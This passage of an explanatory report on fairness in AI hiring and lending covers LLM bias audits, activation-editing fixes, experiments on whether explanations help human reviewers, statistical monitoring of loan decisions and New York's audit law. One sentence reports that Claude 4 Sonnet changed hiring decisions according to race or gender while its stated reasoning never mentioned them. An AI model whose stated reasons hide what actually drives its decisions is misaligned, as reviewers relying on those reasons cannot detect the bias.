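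Age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in two studies with opposite results. It had the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, at 3.0 points, and the widest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. The two tests used different tasks and different signals. A name suggests something about a person, while a neighbourhood's figures may also suggest something about a house's value.

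The question put to the model also matters. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate, while most of the other studies asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. A model could reproduce the pay gap in its training text and still recommend women for interviews more often than men. Nobody has established this, but it would reconcile several of the results.

Keita and colleagues also changed more than the name, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When they gave both versions the same words in a test with 300 résumés and four models, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. The male-coded words raised it in every case. Someone who read only the headline result might attribute the effect to the name,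 though it came largely from the adjectives.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered the scores of female candidates, while cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty. They stated each candidate's sex or race outright, which may produce a different response than a name would.

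Finally, models that compare candidates side by side may prefer whichever comes first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects. To check whether a model from the table is fair for its own vacancies, an employer therefore has to run the paired test with its own prompts, job advertisements and output format, and repeat it when it changes any of them. The newest model in these studies dates from April 2026, so the results may not hold for current models.

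### Removing names and asking for fairness

If the name causes the gap, the obvious remedy is to remove it. This worked in the Japanese study described earlier, where the two versions differed only in the name. Karvonen and Marks tested résumés that had no names but included another clue to race, membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Their decisions therefore still depended on race, or at least on something associated with it.

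Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 v2, Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1. With eight of the nine models, at least one racial group received high scores at less than four-fifths the rate of the top group.

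Unlike in a paired test, the applicants were different people with different careers, so the gaps could reflect leftover clues about race, real differences in experience, or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, a hiring software company, and reported that its product was fairer and more accurate than all nine. The result does show that hiding names doesn't guarantee equal selection rates.

Instructions to be fair that work in simple tests fail in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of principles. With plain résumés, all four instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. Under the same instructions, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5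 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) The gap also remained after the researchers deleted the company's praise for diversity, which was one possible cause.

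In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither appeared as a factor in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning didn't help to find the bias.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried three fairness instructions on the mortgage models, including one that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision or the reasons given for it. The instructions didn't consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. They also made the explanations worse by increasing the disparity in how often the models gave "Other" as a reason for denial, a reason applicants can't correct or contest.

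### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed how the model processes a résumé. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in those numbers track race or gender. The researchers removed the differences along those patterns in three steps.

1. They ran texts about, say, men and women through the model and took the average activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1.
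2. They calculated where each group's average falls along that direction and took the midpoint, $b$.
3. While the model read a new résumé, they moved its activations $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If the average is 6 for men and 2 for women, the midpoint is 4, and the edit puts every résumé at 4. The rest of $v$ stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

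They tested the edit on the four open models: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the settings where instructions had failed. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge dropped by between 0.1 points (Mistral) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

The edit also tests whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones. If neutralising the direction for race closes a gap, the model was probably using race, whatever reasons it gave. The researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented scenarios, yet the edit also reduced the preference for graduates of Howard and Morehouse. That suggests the models treated the college partly as a sign of race and not only of quality.

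A lender can use this method only if it has access to the model's internals, which companies that rent GPT, Claude or Gemini don't have. Karvonen and Marks tested only for differences between Black and White candidates and between men and women, so a European lender would have to find and test its own directions for other groups. The edit also doesn't remove differences that come from income or debts, so the lender could apply it perfectly and still approve 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

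## Whether explanations help human reviewers make fairer decisions

In most experiments so far, explanations changed how often people overruled the software but did not help them pick the right cases to overrule. Many organisations assume that a reviewer who sees why the software refused someone will notice an unfair reason and overrule it. A case worker at the lender has only the application, the score, the software's reasons and perhaps ten minutes, so she can't edit the model's activations or run 2,500 paired applications. If she can't spot unfair reasons with what she has, the rights to human review described earlier protect applicants much less.

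### Seven claims and their caveats

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 papers and grouped their claims about these benefits into seven types.

| Claimed benefit of explanations | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair, in some general sense | Notions of fairness conflict, and a model that anyone can inspect may still be unfair |
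| They show whether a model meets a fairness measure | A model can ignore the protected attribute and still produce unequal rates through proxies |
| They reveal where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on an assumption, often unstated, about what counts as unfair |
| They help people correct unfairness | Removing a group's influence on the model can hurt that group if the same features mean something different for it |
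| They help people judge whether a system is fair | The firm chooses the explanation and has a reason to choose one that looks harmless |
| They make people feel that a system is fair | People can feel this about unfair systems too, and a favourable outcome affects the feeling more than the explanation does |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Reviewers often follow the software too much or too little |

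Deck and colleagues object that many of the claims are vague, give no moral reason for calling something unfair, or overstate what the methods can do. They want anyone who makes such a claim to name the method, the kind of fairness, the person who benefits and how the method is supposed to help. One claim specific enough to test would be that seeing feature attributions lets a case worker overrule the software's mistakes about good borrowers in group B.

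### Professors, teachers and highlighted words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) ran an experiment with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each right answer. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It was right about eight and wrong about six, and all six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

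One group of participants saw only the recommendations. Two other groups also saw the words that had most influenced each recommendation, highlighted in colour. One of these groups saw highlights from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". Both models gave the same 14 recommendations, and both were simple enough for the highlighting to show accurately which words had influenced them.

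| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| How fair the AI seemed (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers mistaken for professors | 19.0 points | Wider | Narrower |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%. But the explanations did affect the gaps between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors and 21.9% of men professors for teachers. Gendered highlights roughly halved that gap, while job-related highlights widened it.

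Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, reports that participants who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than those who saw job-related words. How fair the AI seemed made a larger difference. People who gave it the lowest fairness rating overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. However, as ratings fell, overrides that corrected mistakes and those that created them increased at about the same rate.

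A gap can shrink while accuracy stays the same. The AI called six of the seven women in the study teachers, but three of those six were professors. Suppose a participant who distrusts the AI overrules two more of these recommendations, one for a real professor and one for a real teacher. She fixes one mistake and makes another, so her accuracy doesn't change. But fewer women professors are now labeled teachers, and more women teachers are labeled professors. The first error had been more common for women than for men and the second less common, so both gaps narrow.

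A lender might accept that trade but shouldn't describe it as catching unfair decisions. The result also depended on all of the AI's errors following the stereotype. If some had gone against it, the same distrust could have widened a gap. Explanations that give respectable reasons can also mislead reviewers. The job-related highlights made the AI look fairer, and participants became less likely to correct it when it called a male teacher a professor, even though its advice was exactly as biased as before.

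Other kinds of explanation haven't clearly done better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared AI advice without explanations to advice explained with highlighted features, similar examples, or both. None of the explanations made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

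### When the bias works through a proxy

A highlighted "husband" was easy to spot in the biographies, but a loan model is more likely to use a proxy for gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) studied 350 people who judged whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The researchers took real loans, assigned each borrower a made-up gender so that women repaid less often, and trained models on this data. One model used gender directly. Others used the borrower's university, which revealed that the borrower was a woman if it was a women's college.

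All participants judged ten loans, received information about the model, and then judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, so women's approval rate was 67% of men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had changed the prediction.

When the model used gender, the chart helped people notice that it was unfair. When it used universities, the chart had no effect on whether people noticed. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who didn't, so their decisions were less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Participants' comments fit this. One person wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

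The chart also made decisions more accurate, but this was partly because the researchers had designed the data so that women repaid less often. A participant who copied the model's bias would therefore tend to score better.

Between the two sets, participants learned that the model failed the American four-fifths test, and some learned which universities were women's colleges. Among people who had the chart and a university-based model, this information raised women's approvals relative to men's and lowered accuracy by about one point. But people with both the chart and the extra information did not make significantly more equal decisions than people with neither, so the information roughly made up for the harm the chart had done. One participant was unconvinced, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

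Reviewers made fairer decisions than the model alone in every condition, but the chart didn't make their decisions any fairer.

### Bank and personnel staff

These participants were members of the public, and professionals might do better. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one of two AIs: a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. Participants saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, and the researchers told them whether relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

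Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, though bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI they favoured men instead. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply following the software's recommendations.

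Everyone who was given an AI also saw its reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped or hurt. But the reasons and an explicit warning together were not enough to make professionals more sceptical of a biased system. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and found that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

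### Showing reviewers the AI's bias

A more direct approach is to show reviewers the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers repeated each criminal history in profiles of men and women of both races, so neither race nor sex predicted who would reoffend.

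Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart had a line showing how strongly the AI was biased and towards whom, and bars showing how much each feature contributed. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right half the time by design, and its bias figures came from a random number generator.

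For each participant, the researchers calculated how much the accuracy of decisions differed between Black and white candidates, ignoring which group's was higher. They did the same for men and women.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
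| Usability (0 to 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer but somewhat reduced usability. They can't explain why it worked. The effect is puzzling because the chart contained no real information and covered only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank nearly as much as the gap between races.

### How large a gap chance produces

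A simpler explanation is that chance produces larger gaps when people make fewer decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. With 8 decisions, there are only four candidates of each race, so the smallest possible gap other than zero is 25 points. An unbiased participant would have that gap if she happened to judge three of four Black candidates correctly and two of four white ones. With 16 candidates of each race, as with the chart, lucky and unlucky guesses largely even out.

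The size of this effect is easy to calculate, though the calculation below is not in the study. If a person judges $n$ candidates from each group and is right with probability $p$ in both, the average absolute gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy, this gives about 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions. Adding up every possible outcome gives slightly lower figures, which the table uses.

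| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of each race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Gap from chance alone | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Gap by race in the study | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

Chance alone would therefore shrink the gap by 13 points between the first condition and the last, and in the study it shrank by 15.5. The study's last two gaps are slightly smaller than the calculation predicts, perhaps because some candidates were easier to judge than others, which reduces the role of luck. The racial gap in how often participants denied parole follows the same pattern. It was 27.1, 18.8 and 14.4 points, while unbiased people who denied parole half the time would produce average gaps of 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0.

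Daish and colleagues report that before the experiment they ran a simulation with synthetic data and found that the differing numbers of questions had no significant effect. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The simulation may have kept track of which group did better, in which case chance gaps in opposite directions would cancel out and average zero, however few decisions there were. The researchers say that after pilot studies they switched to absolute gaps to stop opposite biases from cancelling out.

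The reported improvement in denials may have a similar cause. Among people denied parole, the average share who reoffended rose from 45.3% when participants decided alone to 62.8% when they had the chart. But half the candidates in every condition reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time must deny more reoffenders than non-reoffenders, which puts their share above 50%. An average of 45.3% suggests that some participants denied so few people that their shares were nearly meaningless.

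*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity between groups are biased if they ignore sampling error, especially when some groups are small, and proposes a corrected estimate. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) offers a test of whether a small group's score is meaningful or only reflects who happened to be in the sample.

The chart may still have an effect. Over 8 decisions, a participant who was truly 10 points more accurate for one race would have an average gap only about 1 point larger than an unbiased person's, so the study could easily have missed both a real bias and a real reduction in it. The researchers could check this with their existing data by drawing 8 decisions per person from each of the longer conditions, with the same mix of candidates, and comparing those samples.

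### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer needs information that lets her distinguish the software's mistakes from its correct decisions. She can't work out which applicants from group B would repay just from knowing that a model uses gender or is unfair to that group. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest helping people think about what information the AI has and what it lacks.

The earlier example of seasonal workers shows how a specific explanation can help a reviewer. A model with no column for seasonal work gave 100 borrowers with employment gaps a score of 40 and refused them all, although 40 of them repaid. If the case worker is told only that the model is unfair and approves half of them at random, she approves 30 who don't repay and refuses 20 who do. That makes 50 mistakes instead of the model's 40. Suppose instead that her screen shows this message: "This score does not take seasonal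 work into account. Among seasonal workers with this score, 60% repaid." She can then look for seasonal work in the applications and approve the 50 seasonal workers. This reduces the total to 30 mistakes, because 20 of the borrowers she approves don't repay and 10 of those she refuses do.

The lender should add the missing column to the model if it can. A note on the screen is for a model that the lender bought and can't change, or for facts that only a person can find out. Besides such notes, the case worker should see the applicant's own entries, so that she can spot errors, and a written rule on when she may overrule the score. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which discusses the study of bank and personnel staff, also recommends giving decision makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender should base those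 figures on many decisions, because an apparent bias in a small number of decisions may be due to chance.

### How to tell whether it works

The lender can test its screen on old loans with known outcomes, although these exclude refused applicants. It should randomly assign case workers to one of three versions of the screen: the score alone, the score with reasons, or the score with reasons and notes about known errors. The score-only version is essential as a control. Goyal and colleagues would have found a benefit from their extra information if they had only compared people before and after receiving it.

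Every case worker should judge the same number of loans, with the same mix of groups and outcomes. The lender should then pool the decisions of everyone who used the same version before calculating any gap, and record which group did better. For each group, it should count overrides that corrected a mistake separately from those that created one. The lender can also run a survey on how fair the system feels, but in Schoeffer and colleagues' study such ratings predicted only how many recommendations people overruled.

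Measuring a change in the approval gap takes more people than researchers often use. Suppose 50 case workers test each version, and each judges ten good borrowers from A and ten from B, among other loans. If approval rates are near 70% and 60%, the change in the gap from one version to the other has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too wide to tell whether a 10-point gap has fallen to 5. With 200 case workers per version, the margin is about 4 points, or somewhat more if case workers differ a lot in how they treat the groups. A lender with a dozen case workers would have to repeat the test many times or run it together with other lenders.

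## Monitoring decisions after release

All the lender's tests so far used old loans. Once a model is in use, different people apply, branches change how they record things, and changes in rents or wages affect who repays. Suppose the lender releases its readable points score. In the first three months, 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply, and the lender approves 360 (60%) and 208 (52%). These rates differ from the 50% and 25% in the old file because both the model and the applicants are new. The lender has to find out whether the 8-point gap is meaningful, and decide in advance what to do if it is.

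### What to record

For every application, the lender should store the features as they stood that day, the score, the threshold, the decision and the model version. If a case worker overruled the score, the record should include their reason. It should also include the reasons given in any refusal letter and the version of the software that produced them, because a software update can change the reasons without changing any decisions. The lender should later add repayments to the same record.

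Records of group membership belong in a separate file with restricted access. The EU's deletion rule for such data makes comparisons over several years difficult. But most of the tests below need only totals such as "208 of 400". The lender can usually keep those after deleting the individual entries, as long as no total is so small that it identifies someone.

### Whether a gap is more than chance

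The 95% margin of error on a gap between two approval rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

If a system approves 60% of 600 applicants from group A and 52% of 400 from group B, the gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of 6.3 points. The true gap probably lies between 1.7 and 14.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If one branch had the same rates with only 60 and 40 applicants, the margin would be 19.8 points, and the true gap could be anything from 12 points in B's favour to 28 points in A's.

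If a branch manager reports only that she found no significant gap, her report is of little use, because a small test can easily miss a real gap. If the real gap is 8 points, a test on 1,000 applicants detects it about 70% of the time, while a test on 100 detects it about 12% of the time. The report should always include the margin of error.

The lender should also compare the gap with what it expected. If its tests before release predicted a gap of 5 points, a result of 8 ± 6.3 points is no evidence that anything has changed.

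### Combinations of groups

Splitting the same applicants by sex as well as by group can change the diagnosis completely.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 300 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% | 360 of 600 = 60% |
| Group B | 124 of 200 = 62% | 84 of 200 = 42% | 208 of 400 = 52% |
| All | 304 of 500 = 61% | 264 of 500 = 53% | 568 of 1,000 = 57% |

The 8-point gap between the groups and the 8-point gap between the sexes both come entirely from women in B. Men in B do slightly better than men in A, and the gap between men and women in B is 20 points, with a margin of error of 9.6. If a lender responded by approving more people from B in general, some of the extra loans would go to men, who had no disadvantage.

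Splitting applicants further soon leaves too few in each group for precise estimates. With four age bands, each combination in B has about 50 applicants, and a single approval rate has a margin of about 14 points. The lender can combine data from several quarters, but with groups of 60 and 40 applicants per quarter, it would need ten quarters to get the margin on the difference between their approval rates back to 6.3 points.

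Another option is to move each small group's rate towards the average, with larger adjustments for smaller groups. Suppose the lender approved 36% of the 50 people in one combination, compared with 52% in B overall. Chance typically moves a rate based on 50 people by about 7 points. If real differences between such combinations are also about 7 points, the best estimate is 44%, halfway between the two rates. This helps the lender decide which combination to examine first. The lender shouldn't use the adjusted figure to dismiss a complaint, because the adjustment assumes that the small group resembles the others.

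### Testing again and again

A 5% limit means one test in twenty raises a false alarm when there is no gap. A lender that tests each month's new applicants separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since $1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$. If it tests 20 rates every month, it should expect about one false alarm a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Retesting all the data collected so far is a little better because the tests overlap, but ten such tests still produce a false alarm about 19% of the time. A lender that keeps retesting indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

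The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and apply the correction described earlier for testing many attributes. With twelve monthly tests, the gap has to exceed 2.87 standard errors instead of 1.96. That is 9.2 points with 600 and 400 applicants, so the 8-point gap falls below the limit. With four planned tests of the accumulating data, the limit is 2.36 standard errors, or 7.6 points in the first quarter, and the gap just exceeds it. Testing less often makes each test more sensitive, but a serious fault could go unnoticed for three months.

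A newer family of methods lets the lender check the results at any time. These methods work like a bet against the claim that both groups have the same chance of approval.

1. Start with a stake of 1, and pair each new applicant from B with one from A.
2. If the lender approved only the one from A, multiply the stake by 1.16. If it approved only the one from B, multiply by 0.84. Otherwise leave the stake alone.
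3. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the approval chances are equal, each bet is fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the lender continues. If the true rates are 60% and 52%, the stake reaches 20 after about 460 pairs, or roughly three and a half months of applications. The multipliers here suit a gap of this size. A lender that doesn't know what size of gap to expect can adjust the multipliers as it goes, provided it sets each bet before seeing the result. It needs a second bet to detect a gap in the other direction.

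### Watching the stated reasons

Repayment takes a year or more to observe, but the lender knows its stated reasons for a refusal the same day, and it should count those reasons by group. Suppose it refuses 192 people from group B in each of two quarters, and the group's approval rate stays at 52%.

| Main reason for refusal in B | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 77 (40%) | 58 (30%) |
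| Missed payments | 57 (30%) | 48 (25%) |
| Short time at address | 58 (30%) | 86 (45%) |

A chi-squared test comparing the counts with those expected if nothing had changed gives a statistic of 8.9. Chance would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. Anyone monitoring only approval rates would have missed this difference.

There are several possible causes. More of the applicants may be recent migrants. A branch may have installed new software that resets the date of every move, in which case about 28 people have received a false reason. The lender may also have updated its explanation software, which is why the record should include the version. The case worker can check a few of the 86 files by hand in an afternoon.

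Main reasons are a coarse measure, since a feature can gain influence without becoming the largest factor for many people. The 2025 work on monitoring with feature attributions, described earlier, offers a finer measure that also needs no repayment data. The lender can train a second model to predict whether a set of attributions comes from the first quarter or the second. If it is right much more than half the time on applicants it hasn't seen, features are contributing to scores differently, and the lender can start by examining those that help the second model most. Both checks depend on the reasons being faithful to the scoring model.

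### When the applicants change

An approval rate can fall even though the lender treats everyone as before. Suppose it approves 70% of applicants from B with steady jobs and 34% of those with seasonal work. If the share of seasonal workers rises from half to three quarters, B's approval rate falls from 52% to 43%. To check whether its treatment of applicants has also changed, the lender can apply its current approval rate for each type of worker to the old mix of applicants. Here that gives 52% again, so the whole fall comes from the change in who applied. The lender doesn't need to look for a software fault, though it may still decide to change the score because it leads to two thirds of seasonal workers being refused.

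Banks often track such changes with the population stability index. If $p_i$ is the old share of applicants in category $i$ and $q_i$ the new share, the index is

$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and an index above 0.25 means a large change. The index for group B is 0.27. But if group A has no seasonal workers, the share of seasonal workers among all 1,000 applicants has risen only from 20% to 30%, and the overall index is 0.05. A lender that didn't compute the index by group would conclude that its applicants had changed little.

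The more serious kind of drift is a change in how the features relate to repayment. After a rise in rents, for example, people with a given income may repay less often than before. The index can't detect this, because the applicants' features haven't changed. The lender can detect it only by comparing predicted with actual repayment for each group.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Comparing repayment between groups too early can show a gap that doesn't exist, or hide one that does. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 2% of loans have failed after six months and 6% after twelve. If a larger share of B's loans are recent, B's overall failure rate will be lower, even though loans of the same age fail equally often in both groups.

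| | Loans 12 months old | Loans 6 months old | All failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 of 300 = 6% | 2 of 100 = 2% | 20 of 400 = 5% |
| Group B | 3 of 50 = 6% | 3 of 150 = 2% | 6 of 200 = 3% |

B seems safer overall only because its loans have had less time to fail. The lender should compare loans of the same age.

A late payment in the third month is a useful early sign of default, but it may mean different things in different groups. Seasonal workers, for example, might fall behind every winter and catch up in spring. Before relying on it, the lender should use old loans to check that a late third-month payment predicts eventual default about equally well in groups A and B.

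Even after waiting, the lender can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. A lender that has promised to keep the gap in true positive rates below 5 points therefore can't compute those rates for live decisions unless it lends to some people below the threshold. Suppose it approves a random 24 of the 192 people it would have refused in B, and 8 of them repay. Each of the 24 represents eight people, so about 64 of the 192 would have repaid. If 156 of the 208 people above the threshold repay, the estimated true positive rate is 156 of 220, or 71%. With only 24 extra loans, the true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 84%. The lender would have to repeat this for several years, or make many more such loans, before it could tell whether it had met its target.

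### A schedule with names on it

The limits in this plan suit the invented lender, and a larger lender could set tighter ones. A lender should write down its limits before release, because a manager who has already seen the gap will be tempted to choose a limit just above it.

| What to compute, by group and combination of groups | How often | Limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entries and the stability index | Monthly | Index above 0.1 in any group | Developer finds the cause within two weeks |
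| Main reasons for refusal | Monthly | A change that chance would produce less than 1% of the time | Developer and a case worker read a sample of files |
| Approval rates | Quarterly | A gap 5 points above the expected one, or any gap that passes the stricter test | Fairness officer investigates |
| Overrides by case workers | Quarterly | One group gets clearly fewer in its favour | Head of lending |
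| Late payments among loans of equal age | Quarterly | Predicted and actual rates differ by more than the margin | Developer |
| Repayment, and estimated true positive rates | Yearly | Gap above 5 points | Board, with a published result |
| Paired-input tests and checks that letters are faithful | At every new version | Any repeatable effect of group membership | Release stops |

The fairness officer should not report to the head of lending, and needs the power to suspend automatic refusals without asking for approval. She should also investigate large gaps between groups that are not statistically significant, since even a serious problem may not reach significance when a group is small.

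### Responding to a confirmed gap

Before changing the model, the lender should check whether the gap recurs in the next quarter's applications. If there were no real gap, two quarters in a row would show a statistically significant gap in the same direction at the 5% level only about once in 800 times. In the meantime, the lender can check for data errors, which are the easiest cause to fix.

Retraining makes sense if the meaning of the features has changed. It is a poor response if the problem is that the new records come only from people the old model approved. A retrained model is a new model, so all the pre-release tests apply again. The lender must also keep the promise in its refusal letters about how long the old score will apply.

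Changing the thresholds is quicker. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalized odds with a finished model. The lender plots each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. It can also reach any point on the line between two plotted points by choosing randomly between their thresholds. It then picks, from the points both groups can reach, the one with the least costly mistakes.

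The lender's first model approved 70% of good borrowers in A and 60% in B. If only its yes-or-no decisions are available, the best way to equalize both groups' error rates is to randomly refuse one in eleven of the 300 people it had approved in A and randomly approve one in eleven of the 300 it had refused in B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 63.6% and a false positive rate of 18.2%, but mistakes rise from 232 per 1,000 to about 269. Access to the model's scores usually allows a better result. Equal opportunity needs only a lower threshold for B, with no random decisions if the scores are fine-grained enough.

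The method carries considerable legal risk because it uses each person's group at the moment of decision. This risks direct discrimination in the EU and conflicts with the American ban on using race or sex in lending. The method also leads to worse explanations. The lender would have to tell an applicant from group A with a score of 48 that she would have got the loan if she belonged to group B, and an applicant rejected by the lottery would have no reason for it in her file.

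Moving the threshold for everyone avoids both problems and sometimes works. Suppose 38 people in each group scored between 45 and 50 with the first model, and 18 of the 38 in each group repaid. Lowering the threshold to 45 would raise the true positive rate to 75% in both groups, from 70% in A and 60% in B. The lender would make 36 more good loans and 40 more bad ones. The gap closes because the 18 extra good borrowers are a larger share of B's 120 good borrowers than of A's 360. The lender has to check whether this would work, because it depends on where the good borrowers in each group score.

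Manual review suits a fault that the lender can describe, such as the missing information on seasonal work. A general instruction to watch for unfairness is unlikely to help, given how reviewers performed in the experiments described earlier. If the gap is large and nobody can find the cause, the lender should withdraw the model. Before switching to a replacement, the lender should know how it treats the two groups.

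### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit" because these audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender.

The main figure in such an audit is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For the lender's first quarter it would be 52/60, or 87%, which passes the American four-fifths test even though the gap is probably real. At a branch with 40 applicants from B, the ratio could fall below 80% by chance. The ratio also can't show why the tool made its decisions. Nor can it show whether the tool rejects qualified people more often in one group, because the auditor can calculate it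 without knowing who was qualified.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only factor, is the most important factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer that counts the software's ranking as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

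The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review in December 2025 of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. His staff checked 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had also reviewed. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, and made 13 recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that they called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

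According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often don't know that software is screening them. Enforcement that relies on complaints can't work if the people affected don't know they have anything to complain about. A fairness law can therefore fail when employers don't give applicants even the basic explanation that they used a tool.

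### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did far more checking than New York requires, and its experience is the best public record of what monitoring can find. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to screen welfare applications and pick out those worth investigating, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of the investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article.

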